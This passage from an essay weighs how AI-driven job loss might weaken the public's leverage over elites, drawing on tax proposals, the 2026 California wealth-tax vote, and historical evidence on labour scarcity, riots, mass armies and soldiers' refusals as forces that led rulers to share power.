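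Many economists therefore favour taxes on spending, at least while labour's share is falling. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reaches this conclusion, but one of its formulas shows the drawback. With a 25 per cent tax on purchases, someone who spends an entire basic income of $20,000 can buy goods worth only $16,000 before tax, a loss of a fifth. An owner who saves nine-tenths of a large income loses about 2 per cent. A government can offset the recipient's loss by paying a larger basic income, but the owner's fortune still grows almost untaxed.

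Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text that models read and write and that companies already bill for. At a rate of 10 per cent, $1 of usage would produce 10 cents of tax. The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count and report it. The customer's country would collect the tax, so even countries with no AI industry would get some revenue. The proposal would exempt business use to avoid discouraging investment. But a company that replaces its accountants with AI is a business user, so the exemption would leave much of the automation that causes the fiscal problem untaxed. Goldstein and Salib reject special taxes on AI. In a conversation with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, they treat inequality as a rather boring problem with a known solution, which is to tax the rich and transfer the money.

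Others would share ownership in advance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an essay in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once proposed taxing capital instead of labour and using the proceeds to give citizens a direct stake. OpenAI now recommends a national wealth fund that AI companies would help finance, according to Fortune (2026). In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne calls for a National AI Dividend Fund. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) discusses Julian Le Grand's "universal basic capital", which would give every citizen an equity stake.

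Senator Bernie Sanders has gone furthest, with a June 2026 bill that would give the public a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue would hand over the shares through a one-time tax (Quartz, 2026). Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and oppose decisions that harmed ordinary Americans.

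Such a fund would do more to spread income than to spread power. A president with a compliant Senate could fill the commission with loyalists and gain a large say in every major AI company, which would move the country closer to having the state as sole owner. The state would also profit from the companies it was supposed to regulate. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may welcome a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making money. Holding the shares in individual accounts would avoid much of this, provided people in need did not quickly sell them to the rich.

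### What happened when Californians voted on a wealth tax

Sharing AI wealth is popular in surveys. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69 per cent of Americans support making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. In November 2026, Californians rejected a milder measure, a one-time 5 per cent tax on billionaires' wealth, by 52.8 per cent to 47.2. A health workers' union had put the tax on the ballot and estimated that it would raise $100 billion.

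Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat California's proposed wealth tax, according to Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax*. That is about 38 cents for every $100 that the union backing the tax hoped to raise. They also paid for most of a $159 million campaign for a rival measure, which prohibits new taxes on assets such as shares, business holdings and intellectual property. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, point out that the measure will stop legislators from trying even a better-designed wealth tax. California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, therefore cannot impose new taxes on their owners' shares unless the measure is undone by another popular vote.

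Money was only one of the causes. The Democratic governor and the state's largest teachers' union opposed the tax, partly because a single payment would not fix the budget. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) also reports that Californians extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000 in the same election. Voters in Washington upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado adopted higher rates for high earners, after campaigns that cost far less.

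These results partly support Goldstein and Salib. Voters do tax the rich, even when most voters have jobs, and a jobless majority would presumably be more willing to. But voters found it easier to tax high incomes than great fortunes, and AI enriches its owners largely by raising the value of shares they do not have to sell. The vote also weakens the claim that a few very rich owners are easy targets. They had few votes themselves, but they could afford to influence millions of other voters, and a larger threatened tax would give them reason to spend more.

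### Whether votes would count without power behind them

All these remedies depend on elections. Suppose a jobless majority elects a government that promises to take half of every AI company. The defeated president has to leave, judges have to uphold the new law, and somebody has to enforce it against companies whose machines run the power grid. In the past, a leader who ignored such a result risked strikes, unpaid taxes and mutiny. If machines have removed those risks, the people who command the machines need some other reason to comply.

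Habit is one reason elections can keep elites in check. Losing parties accept defeat because they expect to win another time, and officials follow the rules because they expect their colleagues to. These expectations can outlive the conditions that created them, since nobody wants to be the first to break a rule that everyone else may defend, though they are weakest when one election decides everything.

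Owners of AI companies also have a selfish interest in upholding the law. Their shares are claims that courts enforce, and a ruler who could ignore an election could also ignore those claims. Chinese entrepreneurs have found that great wealth offers little protection from a party that is accountable to nobody. American billionaires who lose half their fortunes to a lawful tax may still be safer than those who help a president abolish elections. But this self-interest protects property more reliably than it protects the vote, and some owners may think they can control the president they help.

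Divided government makes a seizure of power harder, because courts, legislatures and state governments would each have to give way. Goldstein and Salib observe that no institution in history has had uncontested economic and military dominance, and they see no obvious way for one to emerge from a liberal democracy. Hadshar is less confident. She told Qureshi that existing checks and balances developed to work at human speed, and that a vast AI workforce might bypass them. For example, a plan that takes four days could be finished months before a court has heard the case against it.

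Rivalry among elites is probably the strongest support for elections. Generals, party leaders and company heads who cannot be sure of winning a fight have good reason to settle their disputes by vote. They might keep elections going even if the public had no other leverage. It is less certain that the public would gain much. Politicians who compete for votes have to offer voters something, but rivals can also agree to keep certain subjects off the ballot. California's billionaires were business rivals, yet they worked together lawfully to remove a whole class of taxes from the legislature's control.

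Goldstein and Salib's theory has a gap. Selectorate theory explains why a leader who needs many votes looks after many people, but not why a leader who could stop needing votes would choose not to. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vote is a believable promise because taking it away requires a coup, and automation makes a coup easier and more rewarding. Goldstein and Salib accept part of this. They told Moorhouse that AI could make autocracy more competitive, since loyal machines could replace the officials and soldiers a dictator now has to satisfy, and that preserving democratic control would need a response.

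The case that elections, property and taxation will keep elites in check is strong for a country with independent courts, several evenly matched AI companies and armed forces that no one person controls. The more likely failure there is that everyone still honours election results, but each election decides less than the last. The case is weak once a head of state commands an automated army or one company is far ahead of its rivals, because the remaining laws and habits would then work only if the people they are meant to restrain chose to follow them.

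### Whether rights and shares have to come first

If votes may lose their power, people have reason to use them early. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a tax on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that institutional reforms "alone won't be stable" once people are no longer needed. The two want to prolong the period in which AI assists workers, so that more people can acquire skills, savings and a stake in the new economy. They also worry that a society that noticed the danger and automated its workforce within a single election cycle would hardly have time to legislate.

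Workers with leverage have already used it to limit automation. Dorrell describes how Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scripts. American dockworkers demanded a total ban on automated cranes, gates and lorries. They did not get it, but they secured a promise that ports would not bring in fully automated equipment.

Goldstein and Salib's reasoning favours more patience. They value democracy partly because it corrects mistakes, and nobody yet knows which companies will profit from AI, how far wages will fall or which taxes will work. A government that set the details now would probably get some wrong. But acting too early is easier to correct than acting too late, because voters can repeal an unnecessary tax while they still have power but may be unable to pass a necessary one after they lose it.

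An early settlement would last longer if it gave many people a definite benefit to defend. A monthly dividend to every household, like an old-age pension, would be harder to cancel than a promise to tax AI companies later. A ruler who feared nobody could still cancel it. Securing shares early would therefore help most if it also kept ownership and command divided, so that no ruler became that powerful. The owners of AI also have reason to act early. In California, technology billionaires responded to a proposed wealth tax by financing a ban on future ones.

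## Did the need for workers make elites share power?

Drago and Laine want AI to keep assisting workers for as long as possible because they believe ordinary people have rights because their labour is needed. If they are right, people should have gained freedom when labour was scarce, and the vote where employers depended on them most. In Europe, scarcity freed workers in some countries but not in others, and the best evidence suggests that elites extended the vote more because they feared disorder than because they needed labour.

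### Labour after the Black Death

Between 1346 and 1353 the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people. Many of the survivors were serfs, who owed work or dues to a lord and could not freely leave his land. Far fewer people were left to farm the same amount of land, so each worker became more valuable. In 1351 the English Parliament ordered labourers to accept pre-plague wages, but lords who were short of workers kept outbidding one another. Wages rose, and serfdom had largely died out in England by about 1500. In much of eastern Europe, landlords increased their control over peasants instead, and serfdom lasted into the nineteenth century.

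Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from the Black Death about whether a shortage of workers makes them freer. Michael Postan and other historians argued that scarcity freed western European peasants by letting them demand better terms. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarcity causes serfdom, because landlords gain most from forbidding workers to leave when wages would otherwise be high. The Caribbean fits Domar's theory, since Europeans brought slaves to islands whose native population had collapsed. But *Contagious Coercion* (2023) recounts the historian Robert Brenner's objection that western Europe lost a comparable share of its people and became freer.

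Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which either outcome is possible. An employer first decides how much to spend on "guns", meaning guards, friendly courts and anything else that makes leaving dangerous. He then offers the worker a contract, and a worker who refuses it gets ū − g, where ū is what he could earn elsewhere and g is the harm the employer can do him as he leaves. If a job in town is worth 10 to a serf and his lord can inflict harm worth 4, the lord has to offer him only 6.

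Force is most useful to employers who want hard work. An employer who cannot watch his workers all day pays them for good results, so he pays more often when they work harder. Guns let him pay less each time. He therefore buys more of them when a worker's output is worth more, and fewer when the worker has good alternatives. As a result, a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer, who has less reason to threaten him.

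Scarcity of workers raises both the value of a worker's output and the value of his alternatives, and whether force becomes more profitable depends on which rises more. Suppose that before the plague a peasant's harvest is worth 20 and his best alternative is worth 10. In the west, the harvest rises to 24, but towns competing for labour raise the alternative to 18, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 6 and force becomes less profitable. In the east, western demand for grain raises the harvest to 28, while the few weak towns offer only 12. Force becomes more profitable there because the gap grows to 16. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think something like this happened, but they did not measure either value, so their explanation remains only plausible.

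Later evidence from Britain also suggests that employers may respond to a shortage of workers with force. Under the Master and Servant laws, an employer could have a worker jailed for leaving before his contract ended. The economists Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that employers prosecuted more workers when demand for labour rose. Parliament abolished these penalties in 1875, eight years after many urban workmen gained the vote. In this case, workers seem to have gained political power before freedom at work, the reverse of the order that the argument from labour requires.

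The need for workers helped peasants who had somewhere else to go, but even they gained only higher wages and the freedom to move. English farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884, more than five hundred years after the Black Death.

### The Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

By 1830 English farm labourers were no longer scarce. Threshing grain by hand had given them work in winter, but farmers were buying machines to do it. That August, labourers in Kent began to smash the machines, burn haystacks and extort money and food. Landowners received threatening letters signed in the name of an imaginary Captain Swing. The unrest spread across the south and east, and historians have counted 2,818 riots.

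Britain was also deciding whether to reform Parliament. At most 3 per cent of English people could vote, and the growing industrial cities outside London had almost no members of Parliament. The Whigs, who took office under Earl Grey in November 1830, proposed to give seats to these cities and the vote to more property owners. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved their bill by 302 to 301. That margin was too small to overcome the House of Lords, so Grey asked the king for a new election, which became almost a referendum on reform.

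Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. The Whigs and their Radical allies won 43 per cent of the seats in the average constituency in 1830 and 57 per cent in 1831. They did about 14 percentage points better where more than one riot had broken out nearby than in otherwise similar places. This effect could account for about three-quarters of their national gain.

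The riots themselves probably changed votes, rather than just breaking out in places that were already turning towards reform. To separate these possibilities, Aidt and Franck used the fact that the unrest spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, the Kentish village where it began. With each extra day's walk from Sevenoaks, there were fewer riots and the Whigs' share of seats was 2.6 percentage points lower. Neither the riots nor the distance from Sevenoaks predicted the result of the 1830 election, which took place before the unrest peaked.

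The voters who switched did not mean to give the labourers anything. The Act roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4 and 6 per cent of the population, by adding people with a moderate amount of property. Troops had put down the riots, and the rioters still could not vote. Aidt and Franck think voters feared the rural poor would ally with discontented people higher up, especially after the French overthrew their king in July 1830. Reform won over the people who might have led the poor in a revolution.

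Fear was only one cause of reform. The Whig leaders had wanted it before the riots, and their bill had to clear several other obstacles, including the House of Lords. Aidt and Franck believe that Parliament would have reformed itself eventually, but not in 1832. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (2019), a later study of the one-vote majority of March 1831, they found that peaceful campaigning and MPs' own political interests mattered. Violence in towns had some influence on the MPs, but violence in the countryside had none, and apparently had more effect on the voters who lived near it. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report that the threat of revolution also prompted reforms elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

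This is much better evidence for fear of revolt than for dependence on labour. Machines were taking the rioters' work, so a strike would have done them little good, but they could still burn barns. They helped bring about a major British reform even as the economy needed them less and less, though the reform benefited other people.

### Why rebellious Russian peasants received fewer seats

Tsar Alexander II of Russia, who feared that the serfs would otherwise free themselves by revolt, abolished serfdom in 1861. Three years later he created elected local assemblies, called zemstva, which could levy taxes and pay for schools and health care. The law fixed how many seats landowners, urban property owners and peasants would hold in each district. Peasants received about 41 per cent of the seats on average, but their share ranged from 15 to 69 per cent. Assemblies with more peasants taxed the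 nobility more and spent more on public services.

*Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) compares the peasants' share of seats in 365 districts with the number of years between 1851 and 1863 in which peasants there caused disturbances. In a simple comparison, the peasants' share was about one percentage point lower in a fairly restless district than in a fairly quiet one. But the chronicles of unrest are incomplete, so the paper also estimates unrest from the proportion of serfs in each district, since serfs had rebelled more than other peasants. By this method, greater unrest cut the peasants' share from 48.3 per cent in the quiet district to 38.5 per cent in the restless one.

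The larger estimate is valid only if serfdom affected seat allocation solely by causing unrest. Nobles in districts full of former serfs had more to lose from peasant government, so they may have obtained extra seats. Castañeda Dower and colleagues reply that officials in St Petersburg set the numbers without much help from local nobles. They also got similar, though less precise, results when they estimated unrest from religious divisions. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

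Oddly, Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts this direction. People who can threaten revolt nearly every year can collect concessions nearly every year, so they have less need of a lasting guarantee. Castañeda Dower and colleagues adapt the theory to rulers who can give away any share of power, and derive the share they would choose:

1 − κ / (δ(1 − q))

Here q is the chance that people can threaten revolt in a given year, κ is the share of income that a revolt would destroy, and δ is the weight people give to next year's income compared with this year's. If κ is 0.4 and δ is 0.95, people receive 47 per cent of the power when they can threaten revolt one year in five, but only 30 per cent when they can do so two years in five.

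The theory then failed a second test. Some districts had no assembly, so unrest was the peasants' main way of getting anything from the government. Among these districts, officials opened fewer schools between 1860 and 1880 where peasants had rebelled more. They should have opened more there if they were using schools to placate restless peasants.

Castañeda Dower and colleagues suggest other reasons for giving rebels fewer seats. Officials may have wanted to punish the rebels, but in that case they could have given them no assembly at all. More probably, officials feared that rebels would use the assemblies to organise. Emancipation had led to more unrest, and the interior minister wanted to keep out "communists and men of low morality". The central government also paid for the troops who put down revolts, so it may have given local nobles more power in restless districts to make them responsible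 for keeping order. In Solikamsk, which had a long history of rebellion, officials gave the gentry more seats than there were nobles eligible to fill them.

The British and Russian findings conflict less than they seem to, because in both countries those in power tried to deny rebels the means to revolt again. English voters responded to riots by giving power to people who had not taken part, while Russian officials gave the rioters less power.

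### Elites with their own reasons for reform

*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) argues that part of the British elite might have wanted a wider electorate even if nobody had rioted, because having more voters changes how politicians win. In a borough with 100 voters, a candidate can win by promising jobs or contracts to 51 of them. With 10,000 voters, he cannot afford enough favours, so he does better to promise drains and clean water, which benefit everybody. Existing voters who receive no favours therefore gain from a larger electorate, and they will vote to extend the suffrage if they are in the majority.

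Fast-growing cities made drains and clean water more valuable. In the 1830s life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years, and cholera killed 32,000 people in England in 1831 and 1832. Epidemics that began in the poor east of London spread to the wealthy west. As the electorate grew, local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, filtered water and paved roads. Spending on the poor fell from 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century. Lizzeri and Persico argue that one would not expect this if the elite had conceded the vote to buy off the poor.

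The fall in poor relief is weaker evidence than it looks, because the poor did not get the vote in 1832. Many of the new voters paid the local tax that funded poor relief, so they stood to gain from cutting it. Spending on the poor rose after the 1890s, when many working men could vote. Lizzeri and Persico also note that Parliament legalised strikes after the second Reform Act of 1867, which probably raised wages without appearing in the public accounts. They present their theory as an addition to the explanation that elites feared revolution, and accept that both may have mattered.

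Ben Ansell and David Samuels propose another motive in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014). In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the elite fears that the poor will tax it. Ansell and Samuels argue that manufacturers, merchants and professionals who have grown rich without gaining political power fear that the state will seize what they own. They demand parliaments and votes to control the state.

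The two accounts lead to opposite predictions about inequality. A rich elite that fears the poor should resist democracy most when incomes are very unequal. But if democracy comes from new wealth, it should become more likely as income inequality rises, because the rise may be a sign that a new class is growing rich. Ansell and Samuels found the second pattern in data going back to the early nineteenth century. Very unequal landholding, a sign that the old elite still dominated, made democracy less likely. Estimates of nineteenth-century incomes are rough, but the contrast between land inequality and income inequality is hard to explain if elites feared only the poor.

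Both elite-centred theories explain 1832 better than they explain votes for workers. Manufacturers who wanted protection from the Crown could get it from an electorate of property owners, without giving workers the vote. Popular pressure was also better organised before the later reforms than before 1832. A Reform League meeting in London's Hyde Park turned into a major confrontation with the police shortly before Parliament enfranchised many urban workers in 1867. Aidt and Franck note that organised groups encouraged the unrest of the 1860s and 1880s to influence the government, whereas the Swing riots were not an organised movement with clear political aims.

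### What each explanation implies for automation

If AI made human labour worthless, employers in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model would stop coercing workers, because they would gain nothing by it. People would be free to leave their jobs but would have nowhere better to go. The model gives more reason to worry about coercion if automation is only partial. If AI did most office work while data centres still depended on electricians, electricians' work would become more valuable while many of the other jobs they could take disappeared. Eastern European peasants were once in a similar position. Unless employers competed for the electricians, companies and governments would have a strong motive to restrict strikes and resignations.

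The Swing riots suggest that people who have lost their work to machines can still frighten an elite, as long as the authorities cannot prevent or ignore the damage. Automated policing would therefore do more than automated labour to remove this pressure. The riots also suggest that an elite fearing revolt might make concessions to the people best able to lead one, such as Turchin's displaced lawyers, and offer very little to everyone else.

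Lizzeri and Persico's theory is the most reassuring because it doesn't depend on elites needing workers. Rich Londoners could catch cholera from the poor whether or not the poor had jobs. Elites who wanted clean water, safe streets and honest administration would still want politicians to compete by providing them, and would be worse off with a small electorate whose votes candidates could buy. Public education would have weaker support because employers would no longer benefit from it, and Carvalho expects elites to have reason to undo it. The rich would also have less interest in public health if they withdrew into the self-sufficient households he describes.

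On Ansell and Samuels's account, the owners of AI companies would have the same interest in restraining the state that manufacturers had. The Reform Act of 1832 showed that this interest can be served without giving everyone the vote. It would also weaken if the owners became part of the state, and Carvalho thinks national security concerns could turn the leading AI companies into partnerships with the government.

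If elites shared power for their own reasons, automation threatens democracy less than Drago and Laine suppose. Von Knebel cites research showing that most transitions to democracy involved cooperation between elites and excluded groups, and that these transitions were less likely than others to reverse. But elites may have cooperated most readily where they had least to lose. Their reasons for reform also explain why they would limit rulers and improve public services more easily than why they would give an equal vote to people who own nothing.

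### Evidence that could decide between them

Industrialisation changed Britain in several ways at once. It made factory workers more valuable, crowded them into cities where they could riot and spread disease, and created new fortunes. In much of Europe, governments also needed more soldiers. The order of events alone therefore cannot show which of these changes persuaded elites to share power.

*Democratizing from Within*, by Basu, Boix and colleagues, uses individual MPs' votes in the House of Commons between 1830 and 1928 to trace how elite opinion on the franchise changed. If MPs turned towards reform after strikes or riots in their own constituencies, fear was probably important. If they did so after cholera outbreaks, that would support Lizzeri and Persico's explanation. Early backing for reform from MPs with new industrial fortunes would support Ansell and Samuels's.

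The claim about labour needs a different test, using a case where workers became less necessary, to see whether they lost their rights. The American South is close to such a case. Planters had long depended on Black workers and had helped to keep them from voting. After the Second World War, machines replaced the workers who picked cotton by hand, and by the late 1960s machines harvested nearly all of the crop. In 1965, when planters needed these workers less than ever, Congress passed the Voting Rights Act, which protected their right to vote.

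This counts against any simple rule that people have rights because employers need them. It also fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, since planters with machines had less to gain from keeping workers poor and unable to leave. But the federal government imposed the Act on the South under pressure from a national movement and from northern voters, including many Black migrants with factory jobs. If machines did the work throughout a country, it would have no region where workers were still needed and could help those elsewhere.

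## Did the need for soldiers make elites share power?

A government that no longer needed its people's work might still need them to fight. Soldiers can restrain rulers in two ways. A ruler who wants millions of men to risk their lives may have to offer them something in return, and soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse. A country can lose one of these restraints and keep the other. A government with a small professional army, for example, doesn't have to offer the public anything in return for military service, but its soldiers can still refuse to shoot.

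### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

Before railways, no state could feed an army of millions. Soldiers could walk to the battlefield, but wagons had to carry their supplies, and the horses that pulled the wagons ate a great deal. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place after eating all the food nearby. Railways removed this limit, and the telegraph let generals command the much larger armies that resulted. France was the first country to make major use of railways in war, in its Italian campaign of 1859.

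*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) measured the armies of thirteen great powers in the years they were at war between 1600 and 2000.

| Century | Average army in wartime | Average share of population serving |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

They compared each country with itself over time and found that wartime armies were about 2 million men larger after 1859, and that the share of the population serving was 2 percentage points higher. After 1970, around the time cruise missiles became practical, the share fell by almost as much. Neither measure rose significantly after 1789, although many political scientists credit the French Revolution with inventing the "nation in arms".

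The evidence for railways is strong. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops, and the jump at 1859 mostly disappears once the statistical model includes track. The evidence for missiles is weaker, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and have acquired many other new weapons, including nuclear ones.

Larger armies also changed who had to serve. Earlier rulers had mostly recruited the poor or foreigners. In several battles late in the Thirty Years' War, more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command were not Swedish. Until 1872 a rich Frenchman could pay someone to serve in his place. But a state that wanted a tenth of its population in uniform had to take the middle classes as well. Most of the great powers adopted universal conscription only after railways made such armies possible.

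### Votes in exchange for fighting

A state can conscript soldiers, but it cannot easily make them fight hard, because officers cannot see everything they do. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, argue that conscripts fight hard only if they expect to gain from it. The elite could promise them money, but it would have a reason to stop paying once the war was over. Acemoglu and Robinson describe the same commitment problem, with a revolt in place of a foreign enemy.

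In Ticchi and Vindigni's theory, the elite's solution depends on how much it would lose if defeated. Suppose, to simplify, that a lasting concession costs the elite 60 in total, whether as payments to soldiers or as taxes that voters would impose. Suppose also that there is a one-in-four chance that the elite will need the same men for another war.

If the elite would lose less than 60 in a defeat, it concedes nothing. If it would lose more than 240, it keeps paying soldiers in peacetime, because stopping would save 60 but carry a one in four chance of losing more than 240. Soldiers can therefore trust it to pay them, and it does not have to give them the vote. If it would lose between 60 and 240, it wants the men to fight, but they would not believe a promise of money, so it offers them the vote. They can believe this offer because the elite has to honour it soon after the war, when another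 war still seems likely, whereas payments would have to continue through decades of peace.

Ticchi and Vindigni think their theory explains why Germany built a welfare state without becoming a democracy, while Britain and the United States extended the vote. They apply the theory only to mass armies, because professional soldiers fight for wages.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the idea that elites traded votes for military service, using records going back to 1817 from countries where some men still could not vote. Without conscription, a country had about a 1.5 per cent chance of extending the vote to more men in a given year, in war or peace. With conscription, the chance was 2.3 per cent in peacetime and 11.9 per cent during a war. Conscription had no such connection with reforms that gave the vote only to women, whom these countries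 did not draft, which makes it less likely that a general wave of reform explains the result. But the data contain only 47 extensions of the vote to men, so the wartime figure is imprecise.

Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and transitions to full democracy, even just after wars, when returning soldiers should pose the greatest threat to a government. They also found that conscript armies did not protect democracies from coups. Germany shows how soldiers could gain the vote without gaining much power. From 1871 it let all men over 25 vote and required men to serve in the army, but the chancellor answered to the emperor rather than to the elected parliament.

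Britain gave many working men the vote in 1867 and 1884, when it still had a volunteer army. It introduced conscription in 1916 and abolished the remaining property requirements for male voters in 1918. The need for soldiers therefore helped complete a reform that had begun for other reasons. Canada exchanged votes for military service most openly. In 1917 its government needed to conscript soldiers but faced strong opposition, and it gave the vote to everyone serving in its forces, including nurses and Indigenous soldiers.

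### How mass war raised taxes on the rich

Wartime governments also raised taxes on the rich. In the Freeman Spogli Institute interview *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Kenneth Scheve said that income tax rates on high earners never exceeded 10 per cent before 1914. Countries that raised mass armies in the First World War adopted top rates above 70 per cent, and some went above 90 per cent in the Second.

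Scheve and Stasavage, in *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, compared twenty countries over two centuries. They found that neither universal male suffrage nor high inequality was enough to produce heavy taxes on the rich. In their view, mass war led to such taxes because it gave supporters a new argument about fairness. Governments had conscripted labour but not capital, and the owners of capital were profiting from war orders. Britain's Labour Party demanded a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men.

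Governments' enormous war debts, rather than ideas of fairness, might explain the taxes. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, separated the two explanations by comparing districts within Britain, which all shared the national debt but lost very different numbers of men. He located the homes of almost 840,000 British war dead. For each percentage point increase in the death rate among a constituency's conscripts, left-wing parties gained about half a percentage point of the vote in elections between 1918 and 1935. MPs from constituencies with higher death rates were also more likely to support progressive taxes, especially Conservatives, who traditionally opposed them. Tchaouchev accepts that debt probably mattered too. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, add that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

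This history counts against Goldstein and Salib's prediction that a jobless majority would vote for heavy taxes on the owners of AI. In several countries, poorer voters were in the majority for decades but taxed the rich heavily only when a war gave them a grievance that even conservatives found hard to dismiss. Goldstein and Salib can answer that those voters had jobs and so needed the money less. Voters could also feel unfairly treated without a war, for example if a government gave AI companies cheap land and electricity while other people lost their livelihoods. But Scheve does not expect top tax rates to return to their post-war levels, because he thinks drones and professional soldiers will fight future wars.

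A large military can also help workers without any political bargain. Kuziemko, Onorato and Naidu (2026) report in *The Cold War and the U.S. Labor Market* that about a quarter of American men aged 18 to 24 were on active duty at any given time in the 1950s, compared with 4 per cent in the 1990s. They find that the draft reduced unemployment among the young men who remained civilians. The end of the draft accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in young men's unemployment, relative to older men's, over the next ten years.

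Inequality fell instead because the government bought so many weapons. Orders for equipment created factory jobs for less-skilled workers and reduced the share of income going to the richest tenth, especially in states with strong unions. The decline in these orders between the 1950s and the 1990s explains about 8 per cent of the later rise in that share. Military spending on research had little or no such effect. A defence budget that moved from tanks to software would therefore probably help ordinary workers less, even if it stayed the same size.

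### Democracy spread while armies shrank

Democracy expanded after about 1970, when it should have weakened if rulers had shared power because they needed mass armies. It spread to Portugal, Greece and Spain in the 1970s, to much of Latin America in the 1980s, and to most of eastern Europe after 1989. The number of democracies more than doubled between 1974 and 2000.

This refutes the claim that a country needs a mass army to become or remain a democracy, but not the narrower claim that mass armies helped earlier generations win the vote, because institutions can outlast the conditions that created them. Smaller armies may also weaken democracy only after a delay. Many countries in western Europe kept conscription until the 1990s or later, and democracy has since lost ground. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023.

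But the timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both were still democracies half a century later. Turkey became much more authoritarian in the 2010s even though it kept conscription. An explanation that allows for a delay of any number of decades is also nearly impossible to disprove.

Tax history is better evidence of what happens when rulers stop needing mass armies. As memories of the world wars faded, so did the argument that the rich owed something to the men who had fought, and top tax rates fell steeply in most of the countries that Scheve and Stasavage studied. But people kept the vote, which Acemoglu and Robinson consider harder to take back than a payment. Automated armies alone would therefore be unlikely to take the vote from people who already have it. People under dictatorships have more to lose, because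 their rulers would never have to offer them the bargain that Canada offered its soldiers in 1917.

### When soldiers refuse to fire

Even a small army can decide whether a ruler survives an uprising. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth once suspected that only violence had achieved major political change. To test this, Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or liberate a territory between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as the violent ones.

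Chenoweth and Stephan (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, attribute this largely to the effect of unarmed campaigns on a government's own supporters. Armed rebellion involves relatively few people and gives the government an excuse to shoot. An unarmed movement can attract pensioners, students and civil servants, some of whom have relatives in the police or army. Soldiers are more reluctant to fire on such a crowd and may join it instead. Peter Levine, in his notes on their later book of the same title, reports that 60 per cent of the larger nonviolent campaigns produced defections from the security forces. Chenoweth published a correction to the book in 2026, so its figures may change.

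The comparison may overstate the advantage of nonviolence, because people are more likely to take up arms where a government is too brutal for peaceful protest to have much chance. But individual cases show how much can depend on the armed men sent to stop a protest. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. The conductor Kurt Masur and five others, including three local Communist Party officials, appealed for calm over the city's loudspeakers. Some militiamen had already failed to report for duty. The acting party chief in Leipzig telephoned Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time, and told his forces to hold back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

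Four months before the Leipzig march, the Chinese government had faced similar crowds in Beijing. Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against them, and the army court-martialled him. Other commanders obeyed, and soldiers brought in from outside the city killed hundreds of people or more. Refusal protects a crowd only if the ruler cannot find somebody else to carry out the order. Machines that always obeyed would give every ruler an alternative to soldiers who refused, even if there were too few machines to fight a war.

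Unarmed campaigns have become less successful even without rulers using such machines. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that about 65 per cent of nonviolent revolutions succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 per cent after 2010. Armed ones did even worse. The decline is partly because campaigns shrank, from an average peak of 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Movements also came to rely more on marches, which social media makes easy to organise, than on strikes, which take longer to prepare but put more pressure on a government. Rulers have also learned to divide movements and to avoid massacres that turn their own soldiers against them.

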